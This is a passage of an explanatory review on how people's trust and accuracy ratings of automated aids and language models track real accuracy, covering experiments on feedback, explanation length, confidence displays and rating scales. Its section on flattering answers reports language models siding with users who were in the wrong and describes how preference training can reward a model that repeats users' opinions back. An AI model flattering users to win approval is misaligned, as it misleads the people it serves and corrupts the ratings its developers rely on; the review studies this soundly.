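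Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, got a similar result with a much simpler task. Their 24 participants, employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, watched a simulated machine-learning model identify the letters S and H. The correct letter appeared before the model's answer, so every error was obvious. Each participant watched four blocks, two with a 90% accurate model and two with a 60% accurate model, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each block. They clearly trusted the 90% model more.

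Two of the blocks give some idea of how large a difference in accuracy has to be before ratings reflect it, because the model was better at one letter than the other. When the model got 80% of one letter right and 40% of the other, participants rated it higher for the letter it was better at. When the figures were 95% and 85%, the two ratings did not differ detectably. Telling half of the participants in advance which letter the model was better at made no detectable difference, although 24 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

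These were easy conditions for rating an aid. Participants could see every error and knew they were comparing several models. They only watched the model and made no decisions with its help.

### When accuracy changes during use

Ratings seem to follow an aid's accuracy less well when that accuracy changes during use. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) showed 80 people images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which colour was more common. Participants answered before and after seeing an aid's recommendation. For half of them, the aid was right on 50% of the first 50 images, 60% of the next 50, and so on up to 100%. For the others, its accuracy started at 100% and declined to 50%. After every ten images, participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust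 the automated detection system".

Average trust showed no detectable change over the 300 images and no difference between the groups. Participants received no outcome feedback, and the agreement equation from the previous section implies that the aid's rate of agreement with them would have changed little. Suppose a participant was right on 65% of the images on her own and her errors were independent of the aid's. As the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, its agreement with her would rise from 50% to 65%, an increase of only one or two images from each block of 50 to the next.

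However, participants' reliance on the aid did change with its accuracy. When the aid contradicted their first answer, participants became somewhat more likely to switch answers if their aid was improving and less likely if it was getting worse. The trend within each group was weak, but the difference between the two trends was clearly significant. Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that reliance can change independently of trust.

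People may switch more often for an accurate aid because they were less sure of the answers it contradicts, even if they haven't noticed anything about the aid. Anyone who disagrees with a perfect aid is wrong, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers. In contrast, a participant who is 65% accurate is right in 65% of her disagreements with an aid that is right half the time.

Missing feedback does not fully explain why trust fails to follow accuracy. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used the same schedule of rising or falling accuracy, again with 80 people, but gave participants the correct answer after every image. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even though it was the less accurate aid by the end.

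Trusting the declining aid more than the improving one is hard to defend as rational. The aid's average accuracy over its entire record rose from 50% to 75% for one group and fell from 100% to 75% for the other, so people who judged it by that average should have reached the same opinion in both groups. People who gave recent cases more weight should have trusted the improving aid more.

One possible explanation is that people are slow to regain lost trust. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an experiment published in 2025, people's performance with an AI recovered after a run of AI errors, but their trust did not. This might explain why people never put much trust in an aid that began badly, but it does not explain why they kept trusting an aid that began well as it got worse.

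Other experiments with changing accuracy have had different results. Holland and colleagues extended work by Rittenberg and colleagues, who found that trust declined over time whether the aid was improving or deteriorating. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an X-ray screening experiment by Pop and colleagues in which an aid's accuracy changed from either 100% or 60% to 80%. Participants adjusted their estimates of its reliability, especially those who had expected a lot from automation. Pop and colleagues asked about reliability, while Holland and colleagues asked about trust, which may explain part of the disagreement. An abrupt change may also be easier to notice than five small ones.

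The table compares the four experiments described in detail above.

| Experiment | Aid's accuracy | Could participants see errors? | Trust scale | Did trust follow accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 65% or 90% "reliable", for different people | Yes | 1–5 | Yes: 2.30 and 3.14 |
| Stites and colleagues | 60% and 90%, for the same people | Yes | 1–5 | Yes |
| Holland and colleagues | 50% rising to 100%, or the reverse | No | 0–100 slider | No |
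| Holland and Neyedli | 50% rising to 100%, or the reverse | Yes | Slider from "disagree" to "agree" | No, but higher if the aid began well |

### Underestimating automation

These four experiments measured users' trust in the aid, not their estimates of how often it was right, so they cannot show whether accuracy ratings match the aid's actual accuracy.

In older research on automation, people usually underestimated the accuracy of aids that were good but imperfect. Zhang and colleagues review several examples. A common explanation is that people expect machines not to make mistakes (a "perfect automation schema"), so each error stands out and lowers their estimate by more than it should.

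In an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), participants did a simulated warehouse task with an aid that was 75% reliable. The researchers told one group that it was 60% reliable, another 75%, and a third 90%. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the 60% group and the correctly informed 75% group both underestimated the aid, while the 90% group came closer to its actual reliability.

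The 60% group may have underestimated the aid's accuracy because of the figure they were told, but that can't explain the underestimates in the 75% group, who were told the true figure. Something about using the aid must have lowered their estimates. The 90% group's estimates may have been more accurate only because the inflated figure offset the same effect.

The 100% limit on ratings may also explain why people underestimate a very accurate aid on average, without any psychological cause. In the face-matching experiment, people who were told "95%" estimated 88% on average, though the typical participant gave the right figure. Nobody can overestimate a 95% accurate aid by more than 5 points, but a few sceptics can pull the average down by underestimating it by 50.

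### Overestimating language models

Steyvers and colleagues found the opposite error when people judged language models' answers one at a time, without being told which were correct. Two of the models answered multiple-choice questions, many on academic and professional subjects, and the third gave short answers to trivia questions. The table shows each model's accuracy and the calibration error of participants' estimates. The last column gives a related measure that counts only overestimates and gives more weight to those made with high confidence.

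| Model | Accuracy on the questions used | Accuracy on a wider set | ECE of participants' estimates | Overestimates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 0.264 | 0.220 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 51% | 0.291 | 0.229 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 85% | 0.165 | 0.084 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between the average estimate and the actual accuracy, because overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out in it. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 55% and an ECE of 26 points, so the average estimate was at most about 81%. For PaLM2, the limit is about 79%. Most of the error for both models came from overestimates, so the averages were probably not far below these limits.

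The participants' overestimates may have been reasonable. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the models had varying degrees of confidence, so hard questions were overrepresented, and participants had no way of knowing this. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a wider sample of trivia questions right, so someone who had formed an opinion of it from ordinary trivia would naturally have overrated it on the study's questions. The evidence of overestimation is also weakest for this model, since underestimates made up a good part of the error in participants' ratings.

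The same explanation does not work for PaLM2, which got 51% of the full set of questions right and 50% of those participants saw. An average estimate near 79% would be much too high for either set. It would also be somewhat too high for GPT-3.5, which got 63% of the full set right.

Participants could do little to check the model's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and it matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

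### The effect of longer explanations

With so little knowledge to draw on, participants seem to have judged the answers partly by how they were written. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", about nine words in all.

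Longer explanations led participants to give higher estimates for both right and wrong answers. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing.

Participants did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Their estimates were lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". The models' ordinary explanations rarely included such signals, even though the models' internal confidence scores were a fairly good guide to which answers were right.

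Steyvers and colleagues then used the existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the internal score, keeping only the judgements in which a participant had happened to see the matching wording. The ECE fell to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o mini, and the AUC rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69. Much of the miscalibration therefore seems to come from what users were shown rather than from an inability to judge.

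Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ordinary explanations sound too certain. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it may produce whatever text best supports that answer.

### Why the two findings differ

The warehouse workers and the language-model users differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Outcome feedback probably explains much of the difference in their ratings. Expecting automation to be perfect can lower people's estimates only if they notice errors, and the participants who read the language models' answers mostly could not. Jones and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, since participants rated an assistant that argued fluently for wrong answers much lower when they learned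 the correct answers.

The form of the advice also affects accuracy ratings. Traditional aids often display only a recommendation, so users have no reason to believe it apart from the aid's record. Language models also give reasons, and the experiments on length show that these can raise users' estimates of accuracy even when they contain no useful information.

The aids also differed in accuracy, and this alone could turn underestimates into overestimates. Take the participant who starts out expecting 70% and gives this as much weight as ten cases. After seeing an aid get 19 of 20 cases right, she should estimate its accuracy at 87%, which is 8 points below its record. By the same rule, she should estimate 60% for an aid that gets 11 of 20 right, which is 5 points above its record. Without feedback, she has no reason to move from 70%, so she would overrate PaLM2 by about 20 points.

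The questions also differed. Users who estimate an aid's overall reliability after using it have to remember its errors, and may give too much weight to the memorable ones. Rating each answer as it appears does not rely on memory, but a user may find every answer plausible. If she gives each of 40 answers an 80% chance of being correct, her average rating is 80%, even if she would have given the aid as a whole a lower figure.

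The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments are now several generations old, so the size of the overestimate may differ for newer models. There is some evidence that the cause persists. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy, without involving users. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so a user who believed the stated confidence would overestimate their accuracy by 9 points. Confidence also fell less than accuracy as questions got harder, so this user's overestimate would be largest on the hardest questions, where she is least able to check the answer.

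As models improve, users could also go from overrating them to underrating them without changing how they judge answers. Someone who gives every fluent answer an 80% chance of being right overrates a model that is right half the time and underrates one that is right 95% of the time.

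## What changes the ratings when the aid's accuracy stays the same?

Longer explanations raised people's estimates of language models' accuracy without improving the answers, and other features of an aid's presentation may do the same. To test this, researchers keep the aid's accuracy fixed and vary what users see. If two groups estimate the same aid's accuracy at 69% and 75% on average, at least one group's average is wrong by 3 points or more. Researchers need to know the aid's actual accuracy to tell which group is closer.

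### How the aid is introduced

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes an experiment of this kind with 418 people in the United Kingdom. They evaluated an AI's assessments of photographs of skin lesions, some of which were melanomas. For each of 15 cases, they saw the photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score (how familiar the photograph was, given the AI's training images) and a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. They then rated their trust in the assessment, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, each on a slider from 0 to 100. They received no outcome feedback, but the 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a bonus.

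Before the task, each participant received one of five introductions:

- *Low information* included no example assessments.
- *Positive examples* showed two assessments in which the AI was very confident.
- *Negative examples* showed two in which it was very unconfident.
- *Full disclosure* showed one of each.
- *Limitations* added a demonstration to full disclosure: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the AI's assessment, even though the lesion is the same.

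The accuracy estimates averaged 72%. The low-information group, which saw no examples, gave the lowest estimates, at about 69%. The limitations group, which had just seen how easily the AI could be thrown off, gave the highest, at about 75%. Perhaps they took the demonstration as a sign that the developers were honest or had tested the system carefully. Whether the examples were positive or negative made no detectable difference.

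It is harder to say which group was closest to the truth. The AI's actual accuracy depended on which of five sets of 15 cases a participant saw. Each set contained at least one false alarm and one missed melanoma, so the AI was never right on more than 13 of 15 cases, or 87%. The paper plots the actual accuracy as lines on its graphs and does not print the figures. (It does give an AUC of 0.95 on test images, but that measures how well the AI's scores separate melanomas from harmless moles. It is not an accuracy, and the researchers deliberately included some unusual cases and errors in each set.)

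In four of the five groups, the average estimate did not differ significantly from the AI's accuracy on the cases participants had seen, which suggests that this accuracy was near 70%. The exception was probably the limitations group, with an estimate that was too high. If so, demonstrating the AI's limitations moved estimates slightly away from the truth. Participants' trust ratings were about two points lower than their accuracy estimates and did not differ significantly from the AI's accuracy in any group.

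The paper acknowledges that the averages may also have agreed with the AI's accuracy by luck. Participants had no feedback, and their estimates did not simply repeat what they had been told in the introduction about the AI's overall accuracy.

The paper concludes that the cases participants saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 7% of the variation in accuracy estimates, but about a third of the variation in how far the estimates were from the AI's measured performance. The second figure is weak evidence that participants noticed how well the AI was doing. Suppose every participant estimates 72% regardless of the cases they see. Those who saw the AI get 11 of 15 cases right (73%) are about 1 point too low, and those who saw it get 9 right (60%) are 12 points too high. The set of cases then explains all of the variation in error, even though no participant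 noticed how well the AI was doing.

Something similar seems to have happened with the trust questionnaire participants completed at the end. The set of cases explained only 0.2% of the variation in their trust scores, but an average of 12% of the variation in the distance between those scores and the AI's performance.

### Is it worth asking about both trust and accuracy?

The three sliders in the skin-lesion experiment gave almost the same information. The correlation was 0.87 between trust and estimated accuracy, 0.91 between trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness. A correlation of 0.87 means either rating accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other.

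If an introduction raises both ratings in such a study, the two increases count as one finding. The correlation also doesn't show that people trusted the AI *because* they thought it was accurate. They may have formed one general impression of each assessment and reported it three times.

The format probably encouraged participants to rate trust and accuracy similarly, since they answered all three questions on identical sliders, 15 times. In the face-matching experiment, where the trust and accuracy questions had different scales, the correlation was only 0.61. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the format may not fully explain the gap. Still, people can distinguish trust from accuracy when they have a reason to. One participant in the image-classification experiment, for example, called the AI accurate overall but its mistakes unacceptable.

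Researchers who can ask only one question will usually learn more from an accuracy estimate than from a trust rating, because they can check the estimate against the aid's record. If they need both, they can make the questions less alike. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used a five-point scale for participants' decisions and a seven-point scale for trust, so that one answer would have less influence on the other. Asking "How many of the 15 assessments were correct?" might also help, since a general feeling of trust doesn't translate directly into a count.

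The two ratings can also be highly correlated but at different levels. If everyone's trust rating were exactly 20 points below their accuracy estimate, the correlation would still be 1.

### Confidence figures that are too high or too low

Many aids display a confidence figure with each recommendation. An aid is overconfident if these figures are higher than its accuracy and underconfident if they are lower.

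Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments, each with 126 people, to see how such errors affect users. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the aid's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. People working alone got 65% of the photographs right. The aid was right on 70% for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. (The researchers matched only the averages, which is a looser standard than calibration at every level of confidence.)

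In both experiments, participants saw ten photographs, rated their trust in the aid, and then saw 30 more without feedback. The experiments differed only during the first ten photographs. In Experiment 1, participants received no help in judging the aid. In Experiment 2, the researchers told them at the start whether the aid was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also told participants after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and after the tenth how accurate the aid had been.

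The last two columns of the table give the share of photographs on which participants switched to the aid's answer, one column for all the photographs the aid got right and the other for all those it got wrong. These shares are low partly because participants often agreed with the aid to begin with.

| Experiment | Aid's average confidence | Recognized that it was too low or too high | Trust in its predictions (1–7) | Switched when aid was right | Switched when aid was wrong |
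|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no help | 60% | 29% | 4.99 | 17% | 30% |
| 1, no help | 70% | – | 5.17 | 27% | 28% |
| 1, no help | 80% | 26% | 5.22 | 27% | 41% |
| 2, warning and feedback | 60% | 76% | 4.42 | 20% | 32% |
| 2, warning and feedback | 70% | – | 5.01 | 27% | 29% |
| 2, warning and feedback | 80% | 74% | 4.42 | 20% | 32% |

In Experiment 1, the aid's confidence figures changed how often participants followed it but did not significantly change their trust ratings. When the aid contradicted their first answer, participants switched 40% of the time if its average confidence was 60%, and 70% of the time if it was 80%. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have missed this 30-point difference in reliance.

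Most participants thought the figures were about right even when they were not. They could hardly have known better from ten photographs without feedback.

When the researchers warned participants outright about the problem and gave them feedback, about three quarters recognized it. Participants switched to the overconfident aid's answer on 32% of the photographs where it was wrong, down from 41%. But they also switched to its right answers less often, and their trust in its predictions fell by 0.8 points. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

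A fall in trust in the overconfident aid is partly reasonable, because someone who had believed the 80% figure should lower their estimate on learning that the aid is right 70% of the time. Trust in the underconfident aid's predictions also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42. This makes much less sense, because the warning meant that the aid was right more often than its figures indicated.

All three groups in Experiment 2 had learned that the aid got 70% of the first ten photographs right, but the two groups with miscalibrated aids trusted its predictions about 0.6 points less than the third group did. Participants' distrust of the confidence figures seems to have made them distrust the answers too. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the aid as they would a coworker, who can seem arrogant if too confident or unskilled if not confident enough.

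The questionnaire may exaggerate this effect. One of its three items on trust in the aid's predictions was whether the AI "uses appropriate methods to reach predictions", and a user could reasonably rate an aid with badly calibrated confidence lower on that item. Asking participants to estimate the aid's accuracy as a percentage would have shown whether they thought it was wrong more often.

The effect of the warnings is also uncertain, because participants received them together with feedback and the comparison is between two separate experiments. Feedback alone probably didn't lower trust, since participants with the well-calibrated aid received it too and their ratings barely changed. More practice might have helped, since most people in the dot-colour experiment learned to correct for overconfidence or underconfidence over 50 trials with feedback.

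### Correcting the confidence figures

Developers can also correct the figures instead of warning users about them. Nizri and colleagues tried this with two models, one that predicted rain and one that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error of the rain model's probabilities from 0.089 to 0.008, and of the loan model's from 0.064 to 0.006. Both models' accuracy stayed at about 80%.

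Participants saw 20 predictions, learned the actual outcome after each one, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Those who saw the corrected probabilities gave about the same ratings as those who saw the originals. The groups were small (30 people each for rain and 35 for loans), so the study could have missed a modest difference. Users would also struggle to detect an average error of six to nine points from 20 cases.

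Another version of the display was deliberately *less* accurate. According to prospect theory, an account of how people treat risks, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A standard formula for the weight that a probability $p$ receives is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. At that value, people treat a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%, and a displayed 10% as if it were about 17%. To get users to act as they should on a 79% chance, a designer would therefore display roughly 90%.

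In both tasks, participants' decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers applied this adjustment to the calibrated probabilities than with calibration alone. Their trust ratings again did not differ significantly. Ratings did respond when the researchers made the predictions worthless by choosing outcomes at random for a comparison group, which reported the lowest trust.

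### Seeing how the aid reached its answer

Ratings can also rise because a display gives users useful information. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a version of the vehicle-selection task from the previous section. The aid recommended the better vehicle on 75% of missions, and participants learned after each mission whether the aid had been right.

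Each participant completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. The high-transparency display also showed the aid's calculations, including which conditions, such as rain, were included, so participants could see when the aid had left something out.

High transparency raised average trust from 2.41 to 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, and participants decided about a second faster. It improved their decisions mainly by making them readier to accept the aid's correct recommendations (91%, up from 86%). They were no better at rejecting wrong ones (73%, compared with 72%).

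The increase in trust was a mistake if users were rating the aid's accuracy, because the aid was right equally often in both conditions. But they may have been rating their willingness to depend on it, and users can reasonably be more willing to depend on an aid whose work they can check. The questionnaire did not separate these two possibilities.

About half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "somewhat confident" or "highly confident" in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these labels meant 60% and 90%, and the aid was right exactly that often. The labels had no detectable overall effect. Average trust was 2.57 with them and 2.44 without them, not a significant difference, and participants who saw them were no better at choosing when to follow the aid.

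The confidence labels affected how readily participants agreed with the aid, but did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong at either level of confidence. When the aid was highly confident, participants accepted 91% of its correct recommendations and rejected 64% of its wrong ones. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the correct ones and rejected 74% of the wrong ones.

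One reason may be that even the less confident recommendations were right more often than not, so the labels alone never gave participants a reason to reject one. The labels could help only if participants combined them with their own analysis, for instance by checking the less confident recommendations more carefully. Participants did spend longer on those, but they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

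### Flattering answers

The displays discussed so far describe the aid, but a language model can also raise its ratings with pleasant statements about the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Earlier research mostly tested whether models agree with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France." *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined models' approval of users' actions.

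Between March and August 2025, researchers tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

Two experiments measured how people rate such answers. In the first, 804 participants each read one of four disputes from the forum and imagined that they had written the post. Half read the answer from the model GPT-4o, which said the writer was not in the wrong. The others read a version in the same style that agreed with the forum. On average, the group that read the flattering answer rated its quality 9% higher than the other group rated theirs. They also rated the model's competence and reliability 6% higher, and their own likelihood of using it for similar questions 13% higher.

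If the forum's verdict counts as the correct answer, participants rated the wrong answer higher. That assumption is very uncertain, because the verdict is one online community's moral judgement, with no answer key to check it against.

In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable or as unreasonable. The approving version again received 9% higher quality ratings, and 8% higher scores for competence and reliability. Participants who talked to it were also more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

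The comparison was rather lopsided because the other version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. People therefore preferred approval to condemnation, and a model that judged each case fairly might have scored as well as the flattering one. We also can't tell which version was more accurate, because nobody outside the conflict had established who was right.

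Participants do not seem to have recognized the flattery, since they described both versions as objective or fair about equally often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In the *Science* paper, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### When ratings become a training signal

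A preference for flattery matters more when developers use ratings to train the model. In the usual method, people score a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. Developers then train a second model to predict these judgements, and adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. None of these steps tests whether an answer is right, so accuracy improves the score only if raters can recognize it.

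The agreement equation from earlier shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the 60% accurate user approves of an answer whenever it matches her own. She then approves of only 58% of the answers from an honest model that is 90% accurate. If a second model infers her opinion from how she phrases the question and repeats it back, she approves of every answer, although only 60% of them are correct. Training on her ratings would favour the second model.

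If she learned the correct answer before giving each rating, the honest model would win by 90% to 60%. Suppose that she checks a share $s$ of the answers, rates those by whether they are correct, and rates the rest by whether they agree with her. The two models' approval rates are then

$$\text{honest: } 0.90s + 0.58(1-s) \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.60s + 1.00(1-s)$$

The honest model gets the higher rating only if $s$ is greater than 0.42/0.72, or about 0.58, which means she would have to check nearly six answers in ten. A more knowledgeable user would have to check more, because a model that repeats her opinions is as accurate as she is. If she were right 80% of the time, she would have to check about 72% of the answers.

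Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards flattery. Their experiments show that people reward approval, but the researchers did not train any models, so they did not test whether training passes this preference on. The high approval rates across the 11 models are consistent with that explanation but could have other causes, such as the models' initial training text or instructions to be supportive.

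A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on ratings from people who had seen the correct answers and another copy on ratings from people who had not, then compare the copies' accuracy. Even without such training, developers may have reason to keep a flattering model, because the participants who talked to one were more inclined to come back.

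## What does a mean rating of 3.2 on a five-point scale show?

Suppose that 50 people use a decision aid and then rate the statement "The aid was accurate" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their mean rating is 3.2. The mean alone doesn't show whether users found the aid mediocre or whether it helped some of them and not others, because very different sets of ratings can produce the same mean. It also doesn't show how often the aid was correct, because a rating has no fixed relation to a percentage of correct answers.

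### Three samples with the same mean

The table shows how many people chose each rating in three constructed samples of 50.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Spread around the middle | 3 | 8 | 19 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| Split | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 3.2 | 1.55 |

In the near-consensus sample, everyone chose 3 or 4, which is the closest agreement possible at a mean of 3.2 when ratings must be whole numbers. In the split sample, 26 people rated the aid 4 or 5, 18 rated it 1 or 2, and six rated it 3.

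Researchers often test whether a mean differs from the midpoint of the scale. The usual test divides the difference by the standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary from one sample to another:

$$t = \frac{3.2 - 3}{\mathrm{SD}/\sqrt{n-1}}$$

SD is the standard deviation in the table, and $n$ is the number of people. The square root of $n$ is 7. The result is 3.5 for the near-consensus sample (p = 0.001), 1.4 for the middle one (p = 0.17) and 0.9 for the split one (p = 0.37).

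Only the near-consensus sample's mean differs significantly from the midpoint, even though 80% of its users chose the midpoint. Their ratings vary so little that even a difference of 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference is still small. A researcher might take the non-significant result for the split sample to mean that its users were neutral, although 44 of the 50 were not.

Statistical significance also depends on the number of people. If 250 people had given ratings in the same proportions as the middle sample, the difference from the midpoint would be significant (p = 0.002), though opinion would be no more favourable.

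Reporting the standard deviation helps, but it doesn't fully describe the ratings. If 20 people choose 2 and the other 30 choose 4, the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98, almost the same as in the middle sample, but the ratings are split into two groups, with nobody choosing 3. The simplest solution is to print the counts for all five ratings, which take up one line.

A mean can also combine ratings of different things. Suppose 25 people rate one version of an aid at 4.0 on average and another 25 rate a second version at 2.4. The mean of all 50 ratings is 3.2, which describes neither version. If 40 people had used the better version and 10 the worse one, the mean would be 3.68, so the mean depends partly on how many people the researchers assigned to each version.

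### A published rating close to 3.2

The 3.2 in these samples is made up, but Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) report a figure close to it in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in each vessel is flowing or has stalled.

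The experiment had four stages, and a simulated assistant recommended answers in the last two. It was right on 30 of the 40 videos (75%) in each of these stages. In the third stage, participants learned the correct answer after each decision, and in the fourth they did not. After each of these stages, they rated the assistant's performance from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

The mean rating from the 47 people who completed the survey was 2.45 after the stage with feedback and 3.32 after the stage without it, although the assistant had not improved. Much of the rise was probably because its errors had become harder to see. Everyone did the stages in the same order, so growing used to the assistant may also have raised the ratings.

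The question was about "performance", which participants could have taken to include more than accuracy. Inkpen and colleagues report these ratings as means without standard deviations, so the 3.32 doesn't show how closely participants agreed.

### Why 3.2 does not mean "64% accurate"

A mean rating of 3.2 does not show how often users thought the aid was right, because it can be converted to a percentage in more than one way. Dividing 3.2 by 5 gives 64%, but the lowest rating, 1, would then mean 20%, and nobody could report that an aid was always wrong. Treating 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% gives (3.2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 55%. Nothing in the question favours either conversion, and users probably did neither.

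The Stall Catchers experiment shows how loosely ratings can correspond to accuracy. Participants rated both the assistant's performance and their own on the five-point scale. In the stage with feedback, their final answers were right 75% of the time on average, as often as the assistant's recommendations, but they rated themselves 3.19 and the assistant 2.45. Perhaps they expected more of a machine than of themselves, or gave themselves credit for effort. In the next stage, the assistant was again right 75% of the time, and they rated it 3.32.

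People can also agree about the percentage and disagree about whether it is good. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes a survey that told participants an AI was 80% accurate, then asked whether this was low, average or high for an AI doing that task. Someone who answers "average" might well rate the aid's accuracy 3, and a researcher who read the 3 as 60% would wrongly conclude that this person had underestimated the aid.

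The midpoint is especially hard to interpret. In the survey for *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), participants rated the statement "Overall, I think the AI's estimates were accurate", and the label for the middle answer was "Neutral". A person could choose it because she thought the AI was right about half the time, because she had no idea, or because it did well in some rounds and badly in others. (The always-correct assistant that scored 4.1 out of 7 for reliability, described earlier, presents a similar problem.)

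The word "accurate" was ambiguous here too. The AI estimated the probability that a card drawn from a pile would be red. If its estimate was 69% and 69% of the pile was red, the estimate was perfect, but the card could still be black. One participant might judge the AI by how closely its estimate matched the pile, and another by whether the drawn card was the color the AI had rated more likely.

Offering "I don't know" as a separate answer would identify the people who have no opinion, and asking for a percentage would identify those who think the aid is right half the time. Identifying people who found the aid good at some kinds of cases and bad at others would require questions about each kind.

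### Unequal steps between ratings

Ratings are *ordinal* data, meaning the categories have an order but no fixed distance between them. For instance, a user who reserves 5 for an aid that never makes mistakes may need much more persuading to go from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4.

Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could relabel the ratings 1 to 5 as A to E, or as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing information. The table applies these numbers to the three samples above. The last column uses a set with the large steps at the bottom of the scale instead of the top.

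| Sample | Mean with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean with 1, 2, 7, 16, 41 | Mean with 1, 26, 35, 40, 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 3.2 | 8.8 | 36.0 |
| Spread around the middle | 3.2 | 11.4 | 33.6 |
| Split | 3.2 | 16.6 | 28.6 |

The split sample has the highest mean with one set of numbers and the lowest with the other. The three means would be equal if the steps between ratings were equal, but nobody has established that the steps are equal.

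Unequal steps can reverse a comparison between two aids. Suppose users choose 3 if they think an aid is right 60–74% of the time and 4 if they think it is right 75–97% of the time. Everyone who uses the first aid thinks it is 80% accurate, so its mean rating is 4.0. Half the users of the second aid think it is 65% accurate and half think it is 97% accurate, so its mean rating is 3.5. The second aid gets the lower rating, although its users' average estimate of its accuracy is higher (81%).

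These cut-offs may also differ between people. If two users both think an aid is 80% accurate, but one gives a 4 to any aid above 75% and the other only to aids above 90%, they will rate it differently.

Most researchers nevertheless analyse ratings as though the steps were equal. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the steps as equal. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference, the main venue for research on human–computer interaction, and found that only ten of nearly 600 analyses of ordinal data used the kind of model they recommend. Rank-based tests are a popular alternative, but some also assume equal steps. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

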